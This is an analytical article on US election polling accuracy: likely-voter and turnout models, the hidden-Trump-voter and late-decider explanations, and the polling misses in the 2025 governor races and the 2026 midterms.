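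| Election | Said they would vote | Said they wouldn't | Irregular voters who said they would | Regular voters who said they wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 87% | 55% | 65% | 76% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 46% | 29% | 40% | 66% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 83% | 40% | 56% | 82% |

Regular voters who said they would stay home were more likely to vote than irregular voters who said they would turn out. The last column is based on only 70 to 122 people per election, but the pattern held in all three. The New Jersey figures are low partly because the sample was limited to occasional voters, specifically Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. Still, more than half of those who said they would vote didn't, even though they were interviewed in the last five days of the campaign.

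People who say they won't vote and then do may have been trying to get off the phone or expressing disgust with politics, or a campaign may have persuaded them later. Forgetting their own voting habits doesn't seem to explain the wrong predictions. In Wisconsin, researchers first asked a random half of respondents about a past election, and about 80% of each half predicted their own turnout correctly.

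Aida and Wilke (2021), in *Revisiting Likely Voter Model 10 Years After*, repeated the comparison with an online panel during the 2020 presidential election. Of the people who said they would definitely vote, 68% had a record of voting, as did 12% of those who said they definitely wouldn't. Some of the missing votes may be errors in matching people to the voter file. People who said "definitely" in October were no more likely to have a record of voting (66%) than those who said it in March (68%). Turnout scores based on the voter file were more accurate than people's own predictions. Given one voter and one nonvoter, the scores ranked the voter higher about 77% of the time, compared with about 63% for people's own predictions and 50% for guessing.

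Errors in predicting who will vote skew a poll's margin only when they favor one party, but they often do. In the elections Rogers and Aida studied, young and Black respondents were more likely than others to say they would vote and then stay home. Both groups lean Democratic, so polls that counted everyone who said they would vote would have tended to overstate Democratic support.

In 2020, likely Republicans were more likely than likely Democrats to vote after saying they wouldn't. Aida and Wilke concluded that a poll that dropped everyone who was 50/50 or less likely to vote would slightly underrepresent Republicans. Among those the voter file marked as the strongest partisans, their figures imply an error of about +2.6 points. That could explain part of the 2020 polling miss, though the estimate comes from an opt-in panel and covers only members the researchers could match to the voter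 file.

### How much the choice of model matters

Pew Research Center tested 16 likely-voter models on its 2014 survey, using the same people and the same answers each time. The results ranged from a 2-point Democratic lead to a 7-point Republican one. The right answer was the 3-point Republican lead among people who went on to vote. These are some of the results, with negative numbers for Republican leads:

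| Model | Seven questions only | With demographics and political views | With vote history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a 60% cut-off | 0 | | −1 |
| Probabilities from a regression | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Probabilities from a random forest | −1 | −6 | −3 |

A random forest is a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits people into groups with similar turnout and averages the results over many such sets of splits. Its estimate was exactly right when it used vote history, but 3 points too high when it used demographics and political views instead.

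This test gave the models that assign probabilities an unfair advantage, because Pew built them using records of who had voted in 2014. A pollster working before the election would have had to use records from an earlier one and assume that turnout would follow the same pattern. Even with this advantage, some of the models missed by 3 to 5 points.

Using vote history improved nearly all the estimates, but the improvement may be due as much to conditions in 2014 as to the method. People who had voted in 2010 favored Republicans by 6 points, while those with no record of voting that year favored Democrats by 19. Giving more weight to past voters therefore moved the estimates toward Republicans, which was the right direction in 2014.

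Cut-offs also depend heavily on expected turnout, as the polling firm Echelon Insights (2017) warned. With Perry's score, Pew got a tie if it kept 60% of registered voters, a 3-point Republican lead if it kept 50%, and a 5-point lead if it kept 45%. The 50% cut-off gave the right margin and roughly matched national turnout. But 63% of the sample voted, because surveys attract people who care about politics, so this cut-off was too strict for the sample. Pollsters have no agreed way to adjust for this, since they don't know in advance how much more likely their respondents are to vote than everyone else.

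### Turnout errors in 2024

AAPOR found that 2024 polls were somewhat more accurate when pollsters gave respondents a probability of voting than when they sorted them into voters and nonvoters. Models that used voter files or several characteristics also did better than models that relied on respondents' stated plans to vote. The evidence comes only from firms that answered AAPOR's questionnaire, and firms with elaborate turnout models may be more careful in other ways. Conditions in 2024 may also have favored probability models. These models give some weight to occasional voters, who leaned toward Trump that year, so they would have looked more accurate in any year when other polls overstated Democrats.

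The main turnout error was geographic. Most polls missed the rise in turnout in Trump-leaning counties, many of them rural or exurban, and the fall in Biden-leaning ones. When AAPOR compared three national polls with the votes cast in each type of county, it found that the weighted samples overrepresented Biden counties and underrepresented Trump counties. Few pollsters had allowed for turnout trends that differed by place.

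A small imbalance of this kind can matter. If a poll has 2 percentage points too many voters from counties that Democrats win by 40 points, and 2 too few from counties that Republicans win by 40, it overstates the Democratic margin by 1.6 points. AAPOR blames turnout assumptions, but unequal willingness to answer polls would produce the same imbalance.

Polls also undercounted people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020, a group that leaned Republican and was especially common in swing states. Turnout models based on regular voters tend to underestimate how likely these people are to vote, and a strict vote-history screen excludes them entirely.

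Undercounting new voters probably caused only a small part of the 2024 error. If new voters make up 15% of the electorate and favor the Republican by 10 points, while everyone else splits evenly, the Republican wins by 1.5 points. A poll in which new voters are only 10% of the electorate shows a 1-point Republican lead, an error of +0.5. Leaving them out raises the error to +1.5. The error can be larger if the poll also gets their preferences wrong.

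### Which party gains from low turnout

Low turnout used to help Republicans. In 2014, people with the highest score on Pew's seven questions favored Republicans by 50% to 44%, while those who scored five or six mostly favored Democrats. Counting more people as likely voters therefore usually moved a poll toward Democrats, especially in midterms. By 2026 the pattern had reversed, and the people most certain to vote in Morris's poll were more Democratic than the full sample.

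Education is one reason, because college graduates vote more reliably than other people. In 2014 they were 30% of adults but 37% of the verified voters in Pew's sample. This affects the margin only if graduates and non-graduates vote differently. If graduates favor the Democrat 60 to 40 and non-graduates favor the Republican by the same amount, raising the graduate share by 7 percentage points moves the margin 2.8 points toward the Democrat. As graduates moved toward the Democrats, the party gained more of the people who vote in every election. Nuttycombe and Foley note that white voters without degrees tend to skip midterms held while Trump is president.

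Voters' enthusiasm also depends on who holds the White House. In July 2026, with Trump in office, Pew Research Center found that 39% of Democrats had thought a lot about the midterms, compared with 22% of Republicans. At a similar stage in 2022, under Biden, Republicans were slightly more engaged than Democrats. Some analysts build this pattern into their polling averages. plusminus4's *How Our Polling Averages Work* explains that its adjustments assume the president's party will do worse among likely voters in midterms.

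These changes mean that the same turnout assumption can cause opposite errors in consecutive elections. Suppose regular voters favor the Democrat by 4 points, occasional voters favor the Republican by 12, and a pollster assumes that regular voters will make up 80% of the electorate.

| Election | Actual share of regular voters | Actual Democratic margin | Poll | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
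| Presidential | 75% | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Midterm | 85% | +1.6 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The errors in this example are small because the pollster misjudges only how many occasional voters turn out. Enthusiasm can cause much larger errors by creating a turnout gap between the parties, which produced the 7.7-point error in the first example.

A party's turnout advantage causes a polling error only if pollsters fail to account for it. In 2018, Democrats were out of power and already did well among graduates, yet the midterm polls had an average error of only +0.1. Pollsters may have predicted turnout well that year, or another error may have canceled out a turnout error.

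Likely voters were hard to identify in the 2026 midterms partly because the usual clues disagreed. Political Wire's *Why Identifying Likely Voters Is So Hard* (2026) quotes NBC News as saying that people's stated plans and predictions based on who they are "push in opposite directions" that year. In a September Economist/YouGov poll, Democrats led by 8 points among registered voters and 15 among likely voters. Cowan argued in *The Likely Voter Screen* (2026) that a narrow definition of likely voters was inflating the Democratic lead. But when Morris reviewed the polls, Democrats were on course to win the House vote by about 14 points, and he judged that the models that relied most heavily on vote history had the largest errors.

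### Whether midterm turnout is easier to predict

AAPOR considers turnout easier to predict in midterms than in presidential elections. Pew's president, Dimock, considers it harder, partly because midterms often involve local issues and voters who know little about the candidates.

The self-prediction studies partly support AAPOR's view. In 2008, 93% of regular voters who said they were almost certain to vote did so, compared with 65% of irregular voters who said the same. An electorate of mostly regular voters should therefore be easier to identify. The small average errors of 2018 and 2022 also fit AAPOR's view, but the 2026 miss doesn't.

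When turnout is low, a turnout gap between the parties also causes a larger error for a pollster who assumes equal turnout. If turnout in the first example were 45% and 35% instead of 70% and 60%, the gap would still be 10 percentage points, but the Democratic lead would be 12.5 points instead of 7.7. Overall midterm turnout is hard to predict too. About 36% of eligible voters voted in 2014, while NBC News expected about half to vote in 2026.

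AAPOR's argument is more convincing about reaching voters than about predicting turnout, because many people who avoid pollsters may also skip midterms. Dimock's caution seems better founded on turnout, since pollsters can't tell from regular voting habits whether one party's supporters will turn out at an unusually high rate.

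## Whether the candidates explain the error

Polls overstated Democrats in all three presidential elections in which Trump was the Republican nominee, so it is natural to suspect that he was the cause. His supporters might have hidden their choice from pollsters or made it late. He might have attracted people who ignore polls and rarely vote for anyone else. Or the errors might have come from ordinary features of a race, such as which candidate already held the office. Each explanation predicts something different:

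| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Trump's supporters hide their vote | Larger errors when a person asks the questions, and accurate polls for other Republicans |
| Late deciders favor one side | Errors that shrink as Election Day approaches |
| Trump brings out voters whom polls miss | Errors for every Republican on the ballot, but only when Trump is running |
| Features of the race move undecided voters | Errors that vary from race to race, whether or not Trump is running |

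### Hidden supporters

The idea that embarrassed voters mislead pollsters predates Trump's campaigns. In Britain, some analysts have blamed polling misses on "Shy Tories" who wouldn't admit to voting Conservative.

In *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, Coppock (2017) looked for hidden Trump supporters with a list experiment, which lets people report a sensitive choice without stating it outright. In September 2016, Reuters and Ipsos asked 5,290 adults online how they would vote, and 32.5% chose Trump. Later in the survey, half of them saw a list of three votes they might cast: to raise the minimum wage to $15, to repeal Obamacare and to ban assault weapons. The other half saw the same list with a vote for Trump added. Everyone reported how many of these votes they would cast, but not which ones.

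The average was 1.548 for the short list and 1.843 for the long one. Because people were randomly assigned a list, the difference estimates the share who would vote for Trump, and that estimate was 29.6%. If people had been hiding their support, it should have been higher than the 32.5% who chose Trump openly, but it was 3.0 points lower.

The experiment makes a large hidden vote unlikely but can't exclude one big enough to skew the polls meaningfully. According to *Errata On Coppock (2017), Statistics, Politics and Policy 8(1)*, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, so hidden support of up to about 3.5% of adults remains plausible. Hidden support of 3% would lead polls to understate Trump's margin by 3 points if those people said they were undecided, and by 6 if they named Hillary Clinton.

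The method also failed one of its own checks. Among people who openly supported Trump, the list should have put his support at 100%, but it came out at 85.7%, a gap too large to be chance. Some people may have miscounted, or some who claimed to support Trump may not have meant it. When Coppock split the sample into subgroups and adjusted for other characteristics, only Hispanic respondents showed a significant difference between the list and the direct question. Their support for Trump was lower on the list, whereas hidden support would have made it higher.

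Because the experiment took place online, it can't show whether people were embarrassed to name Trump to an interviewer on the phone. AAPOR's committee on the 2016 polls examined that question in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023). It found that live phone polls in battleground states overstated Hillary Clinton by 1.6 points on average, while internet polls overstated her by 3.2. If people had hidden their support for Trump from interviewers, the phone polls should have overstated her more. Phone and internet polls differ in many other ways, though, so a randomized experiment is better evidence. The polling firm Morning Consult assigned people at random to answer online or by phone, and Clinton led by 3 points online and 5 by phone. Her larger lead by phone is consistent with people hiding their support for Trump, but the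 difference was statistically significant only among well-educated and higher-income voters.

The Trafalgar Group, a Republican-affiliated firm, tried to correct for hidden support by also asking people how their neighbors would vote. It was the only pollster to show Trump ahead in both Michigan and Pennsylvania. But it also called registered voters who hadn't voted for years, so the neighbor question may not explain that result. The firm overstated Trump's support in all six battleground states it polled.

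Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017), in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls*, argue, against the committee, that hidden Trump supporters did matter. In their two national surveys from October 2016, described in Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016*, more than 20% of respondents named neither major candidate. They think some of these respondents were Trump supporters who hesitated to say so. This kind of hiding is harder to rule out than outright lying. But if Trump's supporters were the ones holding back, polls with more undecided respondents and refusals should have shown lower support for him, and the committee found that they didn't.

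Hidden support is a much less plausible explanation for 2020. Only 4% of respondents in late state polls named neither major candidate, yet the error was larger. Clinton and colleagues found that polls overstated Biden whether or not an interviewer asked the questions. Live phone polls that dialed random numbers had the largest average error, at +6.0, but there were only 27 of them. Polls that combined phone and online interviews had the lowest average, at +2.4, but one firm had conducted nearly half of those.

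### Voters who decide in the last week

Pew's reinterviews of 1,254 voters after the 2016 election found a late gain for Trump. About 11% had voted differently from what they had told Pew earlier, a normal share. But this group favored Trump by 16 points, while in Pew's earlier studies, going back to 2000, such voters had never favored either party by more than 7. Among all the voters reinterviewed, Hillary Clinton's lead fell from 6 points in their answers before the election to 4 points in their answers afterward.

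Reinterviews can't show whether people changed their minds or had been hiding their choice. Still, only about 1% of Trump's voters in the study had earlier named Hillary Clinton. Most of those whose answers changed had first named the Libertarian, Gary Johnson, or said they were undecided.

Exit polls asked voters when they had decided. Late deciders change the margin by their share of the electorate multiplied by the gap between their margin and everyone else's. In Wisconsin in 2016, 14% of voters decided in the last week and favored Trump by 29 points, while earlier deciders favored Hillary Clinton by 2. Multiplying that 31-point gap by 14% gives a 4.3-point gain for Trump. The table applies this calculation to both years, using the exit polls reported by Kennedy and colleagues and by Clinton and colleagues. Negative numbers are gains for Biden.

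| | Decided in last week, 2016 | Trump's gain, 2016 | Decided in last week, 2020 | Trump's gain, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 14% | 4.3 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 15% | 2.3 | | |
| Florida | 11% | 2.0 | 4% | −0.2 |
| Michigan | 13% | 1.4 | 4% | −0.4 |
| National | 13% | 0.8 | 5% | 0.8 |

In 2016, late deciders could explain up to two-thirds of the 6.5-point error in Wisconsin and up to two-fifths of the 3.5-point error in Michigan. These are upper limits, since polls taken in the final week would have caught some of the change. The figures also depend on people correctly remembering when they made up their minds.

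It isn't clear why these voters chose Trump. Many people blamed the FBI director's announcement on October 28 that the bureau was reviewing new evidence about Hillary Clinton's emails. But her average lead in five national tracking polls had started to shrink several days earlier. A statistical analysis of all the national polls did find an immediate drop of about 2 points after the announcement, but it didn't last.

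Late deciders could not have caused the 2020 error. They account for only 0.2 points of Wisconsin's polling miss of about 8 points. A late swing to Trump would also have made the last polls clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but the state error fell only from +4.3 over the last two weeks to +3.9 over the last three days, and the national error rose from +3.9 to +4.4. The 2024 error was also nearly the same over both periods.

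Late decisions are therefore a good partial explanation for the polling errors in a few states in 2016, but they do not adequately explain all three misses. The three errors may therefore have had different causes.

### Errors in other races on the same ballot

Polls of other Republicans are the best way to tell whether the error came from people's answers about Trump or from who was in the sample. Suppose 1,000 people vote and the presidential race is a tie. Three kinds of problem would each make the poll overstate the Democrat by about 5 points, but they have different effects on a Senate race in the same poll:

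| Problem | Presidential error | Senate error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Trump voters claim to support the Democrat but are honest about the Senate | +5.0 | 0 |
| 50 Trump voters who never answer polls leave the Senate line blank | +5.3 | 0 |
| 50 Trump voters who never answer polls vote Republican for Senate too | +5.3 | +5.3 |

The 2024 results look most like the last row. Pasek and colleagues report these average errors:

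| Office | Poll estimates | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| President, national | 60 | +2.5 |
| President, by state | 291 | +2.6 |
| Senate | 197 | +2.4 |
| Governor | 27 | +3.8 |
| House | 28 | +4.9 |

The Senate figure is the most informative because it comes from 197 estimates in 27 contests, and it almost equals the presidential one. The errors for governor and House are larger, but they come from few polls, often in places that pollsters rarely study, so they don't show that polls did worse with other Republicans than with Trump. Presidential polls outside the swing states also had a larger error, +3.6.

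Comparing two races within the same poll is a stricter test, because both results come from the same sample. Kennedy and colleagues did this for 66 polls in eight battleground states in 2016. For example, a Marquette poll in Wisconsin had Trump behind by 6 points and the Republican Senate candidate, Ron Johnson, behind by 1. Trump won by 0.7 and Johnson by 3.4, so the errors were +6.7 and +4.4. But in most polls the gap was smaller or went the other way. In the 24 live phone polls, where embarrassment about supporting Trump should have been strongest, the average error was +1.4 for president and +1.3 for Senate. Across all 66 polls, the averages work out to +2.1 for president and +2.9 for Senate.

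The 2020 polls overstated Democratic candidates for Senate and governor by 6.0 points on average, more than they overstated Biden. Clinton and colleagues found larger errors in Senate polls than in presidential polls, even within the same state.

These comparisons can't rule out that people who hid their support for Trump also hid their support for other Republicans, perhaps to keep their answers consistent. But respondents would have to be very embarrassed about supporting ordinary Republican senators for the errors to be larger for those senators than for Trump. A shortage of Republican voters in the samples is a simpler explanation.

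### Voters who turn out for Trump

Trump could still have caused that shortage. Natalie Jackson, a pollster at GQR Insights, leans toward this view in Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* (2025). She suggests that Trump brings out people who wouldn't vote in a midterm and might not vote for another presidential candidate. If these people also avoid polls, the polls will understate support for every Republican they vote for when Trump is running and be roughly right when they stay home.

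For example, suppose that 95 of every 100 voters in a presidential election split evenly and that the other five vote Republican but never answer polls. The polls show a tie, and the Republicans win by 5 points. If the 95 vote the same way in the midterm but only one of the five turns out, the error drops to about 1 point. This would explain the large errors of 2016, 2020 and 2024 and the tiny ones of 2018 and 2022.

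Trump may also have made his supporters less willing to answer polls. He told them that polls were fake and meant to discourage people from voting. Clinton and colleagues suggest that refusing a poll may have become a political act for his strongest supporters, so that the Republicans who did answer were less loyal to him. They couldn't test this. Boyle, Dayton and colleagues also think Trump voters probably avoided polls rather than lied in them (*The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys*, 2023).

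Distrust of polls can't explain the midterms on its own. Someone who hung up on pollsters in 2020 because Trump called polls fake would presumably have hung up in 2022 too. The midterm polls would then also have understated Republicans, unless many of these people didn't vote or another error offset their absence from the polls. The explanation works best if the people who refuse polls turn out mainly to vote for Trump.

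The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. In the 2014 midterms, before Trump had run for president, polls for Senate and governor overstated Democrats by 4.1 points, more than the average error of 2024. Something other than Trump can evidently produce an error of this size and direction, even if not regularly.

### Incumbents, undecided voters and a state's lean

Campaign veterans often say that undecided voters turn against an incumbent at the end of a campaign. In the Peninsula Clarion's *What went wrong in this year’s presidential polls?* (2016), the Republican pollster Whit Ayres applied this rule to Hillary Clinton, whom he considered "about as close as you can get to an incumbent".

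If this rule caused much of the polling error, polls should overstate support for sitting presidents. But George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Trump, the three who sought reelection between 2004 and 2020, all did better than their polls. Late deciders in most states favored the challenger, Biden, in 2020, but they were too few to matter. Three elections can't disprove the rule, and it may work better in Senate races, but it doesn't explain the presidential record.

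Little-known candidates could cause errors in a similar way, because more voters are undecided about them. In 2020, 6.1% of respondents in late Senate and governor polls chose neither major candidate, compared with 4.0% in state presidential polls. That is a difference of 2.1 points, and the error was 1.7 points larger in the Senate and governor polls. To explain the larger error, about 90% of the additional undecided voters would have had to choose the Republican. Such a lopsided split is unlikely, because the races had candidates of every kind.

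A state's partisan lean is more clearly related to the error. In 2020, polls overstated Biden by 5.3 points in states that Trump had won by more than 5 points in 2016, and by about 3.5 points in states that Hillary Clinton had won by more than 5. Among states that were similar in race, education, population density and COVID-19 cases, the error was 2.5 points larger for every additional 10 points of support for Trump in 2016. Pasek and colleagues found that polls in 2024 were also more likely to understate Trump in states that supported him.

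Some of the 2020 pattern may arise because polls include undecided voters and election results don't. If a poll has one candidate ahead by 58% to 38%, with 4% undecided, and the undecided voters split in the same proportion, the lead grows from 20 points to 20.8. This adds 0.8 points to the signed error in a heavily Republican state and subtracts 0.8 in a heavily Democratic one, which could account for much of the difference between the two groups of states. It can't explain the 2024 pattern, because AAPOR measured that year's errors on the two-party margin, which removes the effect.

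Polling errors are larger in Trump's strongest states, as we would expect if polls miss his supporters. But we would see the same pattern if Democrats in those states were unusually eager to answer, as Clinton and colleagues point out. The pattern could also reflect a difficulty polling Republicans in general, since the states that vote for Trump mostly vote for other Republicans too.

### Separating Trump from his era

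Because Trump ran in every presidential year from 2016 to 2024 and in neither midterm, those elections can't show how much of the error was due to him. Suppose the error in each election has a constant part, a part that appears when Trump runs, and a part that appears in any presidential year:

error = a + b × (Trump) + c × (presidential year)

The variables for Trump and presidential year are both 1 in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and both 0 in 2018 and 2022. The data therefore determine only the sum b + c, which is the gap of about 3.7 points between the average errors of the presidential years and the midterms. The gap could be due entirely to Trump, entirely to presidential turnout, or to any mixture of the two, and more polls from the same five elections wouldn't separate the two effects.

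State polls from 2000 to 2012 had an average error of about −0.6, so polls don't always favor Democrats in presidential years. But comparing those years with later ones can't isolate Trump's effect, because much else that affects polls changed after 2012. In 2012 the least and most educated voters both strongly favored Obama, so a poll with too many people with advanced degrees and too few without a high school diploma could still be about right. By 2016, support for the Democrat rose steadily with education, and the same unbalanced sample overstated support for Hillary Clinton. Trump may have sped up that change, but it could outlast him.

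Pollsters disagree about which matters more. After the 2020 election, Daniel Merkle, then AAPOR's president, said the problem might fade once Trump was off the ballot, or might reflect a wider reluctance among conservatives to answer polls, according to The Conversation's *Election polls in 2020 produced error of unusual magnitude, expert panel finds*. Cohn told Silver Bulletin that the difficulty predates Trump, since surveys in the 2000s already reached too many college graduates. Patrick Ruffini of Echelon Insights said polls had repeatedly underestimated Republican Senate candidates and expected the 2026 races to be a useful test.

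Polls understated support for Democrats in 2025, when Trump was not on the ballot. *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (Draeger, 2025) suggested that other Republicans couldn't turn out the voters Trump had attracted. That is consistent with a Trump effect, but his absence alone should make the error disappear, not reverse it. A reversal needs another cause, such as pollsters still adjusting for voters who had stayed home.

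Even a presidential election without Trump may not show whether he is the cause of the error. Jackson expects the outcome in 2028 to depend on whether the Republican nominee appeals to the same occasional voters as Trump. If polls understate support for a nominee such as JD Vance, who might inherit Trump's following, the cause could still be the coalition Trump built.

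## The elections of 2025 and 2026

Polls understated Democrats in the governors' races of November 2025 and in the midterms of November 2026, although many people had expected them to overstate Democrats again, as they had in the previous three presidential elections. In 2018 and 2022, by contrast, the pro-Democratic error had shrunk to about zero. Analysts agree on the direction of the 2026 miss, but they disagree about its cause and about how bad it was by historical standards.

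### New Jersey and Virginia in 2025

In New Jersey, the final RealClearPolitics polling average had the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, ahead of the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, by 3.3 points. The day after the election she was ahead by about 13, as Draeger reported, although no October poll had shown her leading by more than 7. The Democratic Strategist's *How Did Political Polls Do in 2025?* reports an analysis of the certified results by Sabato's Crystal Ball, an election newsletter, which found that Sherrill still beat the average of the final polls by double digits.

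The Virginia polls were more accurate. The Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, led the RealClearPolitics average by 10.2 points and won by 15.4 in the certified count, a signed error of −5.2. Polls understated Ghazala Hashmi's 11.6-point win in the race for lieutenant governor by about as much, and Jay Jones's 6.6-point win in the race for attorney general by slightly more.

News broke in October that Jones had sent violent text messages. Polls taken before the news came closer to the result than polls taken after it. The Crystal Ball suggests that some people planned to vote for him but didn't want to admit it, which would make them a Democratic version of the hidden Trump supporter. But the polls missed by nearly as much for Spanberger and Hashmi, who had no such scandal, so embarrassment can explain only a small part of the error.

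Morris told Krugman that the average polling error in an off-year governor's race is about 4.5 points. By that standard, Virginia's error was typical and New Jersey's was more than twice the average. Picciano, in *Nate Silver*, reports that Silver called New Jersey a "huge" miss and suggested that polls might now be overestimating support for Trump.

The year's other prominent race, for mayor of New York City, is a poor test of partisan error because the main rival of the Democratic nominee, Zohran Mamdani, was Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor. Polls that named three candidates overstated Mamdani's winning margin and polls that named two understated it, but neither error shows much about how well polls measure Republicans.

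Draeger thought the government shutdown that fall was the most likely reason for the misses. Trump's net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) fell from −6.7 on October 28 to −11 about a week later, as the government cut off food benefits. Silver Bulletin's *a 10 10 night for democrats* suggested that some of this decline might be a short-term effect of the shutdown. Even if each point of net approval moved the vote margin by a full point, which is a generous assumption, the 4.3-point drop would account for less than half of the New Jersey error. It could account for most of Virginia's, but only if the final polls had caught none of the change.

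Pollsters' assumptions about the electorate probably mattered too. Nuttycombe and Radcliffe, in *Why Polls Underestimated Democrats in Virginia*, sorted the state's polls from September on by how the pollsters had weighted them politically. Pollsters who weighted to the electorate they expected in 2025 were clearly more accurate than those who weighted to the electorate of 2021 or 2024. The research group State Navigate, for example, assumed that Democrats would outnumber Republicans by 8 points. It reasoned that in every Virginia election for governor, the party out of the White House has had at least a slight turnout advantage.

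Nuttycombe and Radcliffe were partly evaluating their own work, since State Navigate's poll was the most accurate in their comparison of pollsters who covered all three races. Their evidence also shows that getting the number of Democrats right wasn't enough to make a poll accurate. The firm Quantus Insights assumed the same 8-point Democratic advantage but was badly wrong about how each group would vote. Only 87% of its Democrats and 34% of its independents supported Spanberger, compared with 97% and 51% in State Navigate's poll.

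### How far the polls missed in 2026

Before the midterms, Democrats led the average of generic-ballot polls by about 9 points, but they won the national House vote by nearly 14, so the polling error was about −5. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff, who noted that even a 13-point win, the early projection, would be the largest in 50 years. In *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (2026), the British polling analyst Kellner compared the usual forecast of about 235 Democratic House seats with a likely result of about 260. Democrats also gained nine Senate seats, which gave them a 56–44 majority.

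The average error in individual races was smaller. Morris found errors of −3.3 points for both the Senate and the House, and −3.2 for governors. The average was −3.5 with the generic ballot included.

Democrats beat their polling averages in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polling errors were independent and equally likely to favor either party, Democrats would do at least that well only about one time in 460. But polls of different races share errors, so the 18 races are better evidence of one large common error than of 18 separate ones.

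Stevenson compared the final RealClearPolitics averages with the vote in the races with the biggest misses. The table gives each candidate's share, with the Democrat first:

| Race | Final average | Vote | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | 49.1–46.5 | 55.1–43.0 | −9.5 |
| Georgia, Senate | 51.9–43.3 | 59.0–41.0 | −9.4 |
| Texas, governor | 47.4–49.7 | 52.8–45.7 | −9.4 |
| North Carolina, Senate | 52.8–41.8 | 58.7–39.1 | −8.6 |
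| Georgia, governor | 49.0–48.7 | 54.3–45.7 | −8.3 |
| South Carolina, Senate | 45.4–48.0 | 51.1–46.7 | −7.0 |
| Iowa, Senate | 47.1–47.1 | 50.5–46.4 | −4.1 |
| Ohio, governor | 49.6–45.1 | 52.3–44.4 | −3.4 |

These vote shares are from the afternoon after the election, but later counts, where available, changed them little. On November 24 the margin in the Texas Senate race was still 12.1 points, and Iowa's margin had moved by about 0.1 points.

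The polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead in two of these races, for governor in Texas and for senator in South Carolina. They had the right candidate ahead in Georgia's Senate race, but the error there was more than twice as large as in Iowa's tied race.

Undecided voters alone can't explain the misses in this table. In all eight races the Republican received a smaller share of the vote than in the polls, and undecided people choosing a candidate can't lower anyone's share. In the Texas Senate race, 4.4% of respondents supported neither major candidate. If all of them had voted for the Democrat, James Talarico, he would have won by 7 points, but he won by 12. The polls must also have included too many Republican voters, or some respondents who supported the Republican must have changed their minds.

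This differs from 2024, when the polls had the Democratic share about right on average and undecided voters could in principle have accounted for the whole error. But the list of eight races includes only bad polling misses, so the same test might give a different result in races where the polls did well.

### Whether the miss was larger than in 2016

Rothschild, writing for the news site Axios the day after the election, judged the 2026 polling error larger than those of 2016 and 2024. Morris judged it smaller than the 2016 error. Political Wire's *The Polls Missed the Blue Tsunami* (2026) quotes Lakshya Jain, a pollster and analyst at The Argument, as saying that the error exceeded that of 2016 and rivaled that of 2020. Jain based this on data from the political scientist Matt Grossmann.

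Rothschild and Morris measured polling error differently in both years. For 2026, Rothschild used only the national House vote. He compared Silver Bulletin's final average, an 8.9-point Democratic lead, with Jain's early projection of a Democratic win by about 13 points, and found a miss of about 4 points. Morris combined the generic ballot with individual races and found a miss of 3.5 points.

Rothschild referred to the average partisan error for 2016, which is about 3 points in both AAPOR's and Silver Bulletin's figures. Morris doesn't give his figure for 2016, but it must be at least 3.5 points, since he ranks the 2016 error above the 2026 one. His figure is probably higher than the other two because he counts each race once, and races with few polls tend to have larger errors.

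Morris's ranking is the better guide to how polls did overall, because he used one method for every year and waited until at least 95% of the votes were counted. The average miss in his data since 1998 is 2.8 points in either direction, so the 2026 polls were only 0.7 points worse than usual. In the podcast episode *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, Morris and Nir (2026) reject the claim that polls had their worst general-election performance ever in 2026.

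On the national vote alone, however, the polls were clearly worse in 2026 than in 2016, when their signed error was only +1.0. Later counting widened Rothschild's 4-point gap for 2026 to about 5 points. Kellner calls this the largest national miss in any presidential or midterm election this century. AAPOR's figures support his claim for presidential elections, where the largest national error since 2000 was +3.7, in 2020.

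### The spread between pollsters

Some pollsters came close to the result. Stevenson compared five national firms in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups, using each firm's final poll and the count on November 24. Democrats won all six. The table shows the signed errors of four of the firms:

| Race | Democratic margin | Times/Siena | AtlasIntel | YouGov | InsiderAdvantage |
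|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 4.3 | −2.9 | +1.2 | | −4.1 |
| Iowa | 4.2 | −3.5 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| Kansas | 5.4 | −0.3 | +1.6 | −4.4 | −6.5 |
| Maine | 6.2 | −0.3 | +2.9 | −1.2 | |
| Ohio | 5.0 | 0.6 either way | +2.5 | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| Texas | 12.1 | −5.0 | −6.2 | −8.1 | |
| Average absolute error | | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Average signed error | | About −2 | +0.3 | −4.0 | −4.9 |

The fifth firm, Emerson, had an average absolute error of 7.15 points over four races, with large misses in Maine, Ohio and Texas.

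The New York Times and Siena College had the lowest average absolute error, but AtlasIntel had almost no partisan error on average, because it overstated the Democrat in four of the six races and understated Talarico by 6.2 points in Texas. YouGov and InsiderAdvantage understated the Democrat in every race.

Which pollster ranks first depends on which races are counted. Without Texas, the average absolute error is 1.5 points for the Times and 1.7 for AtlasIntel. In the four races that InsiderAdvantage polled, AtlasIntel comes first with 1.4, and the Times has 1.8. InsiderAdvantage had easier races than its rivals because it skipped Texas, where the other firms did worst. But its Kansas poll was about three weeks old by Election Day, so some of its error there could reflect a real change in opinion.

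Luck also matters a lot with so few polls. The Times reported margins of error averaging about 4.4 points on a candidate's share in these races. Perfect random samples with that margin of error would miss the margin between the candidates by about 3.6 points on average. The Times missed by only 2.1, so it was probably somewhat lucky, although weighting can also reduce chance error. Luck could easily explain the difference between 2.1 and 2.4, but it is much harder to explain the difference between either of them and Emerson's 7.15 that way.

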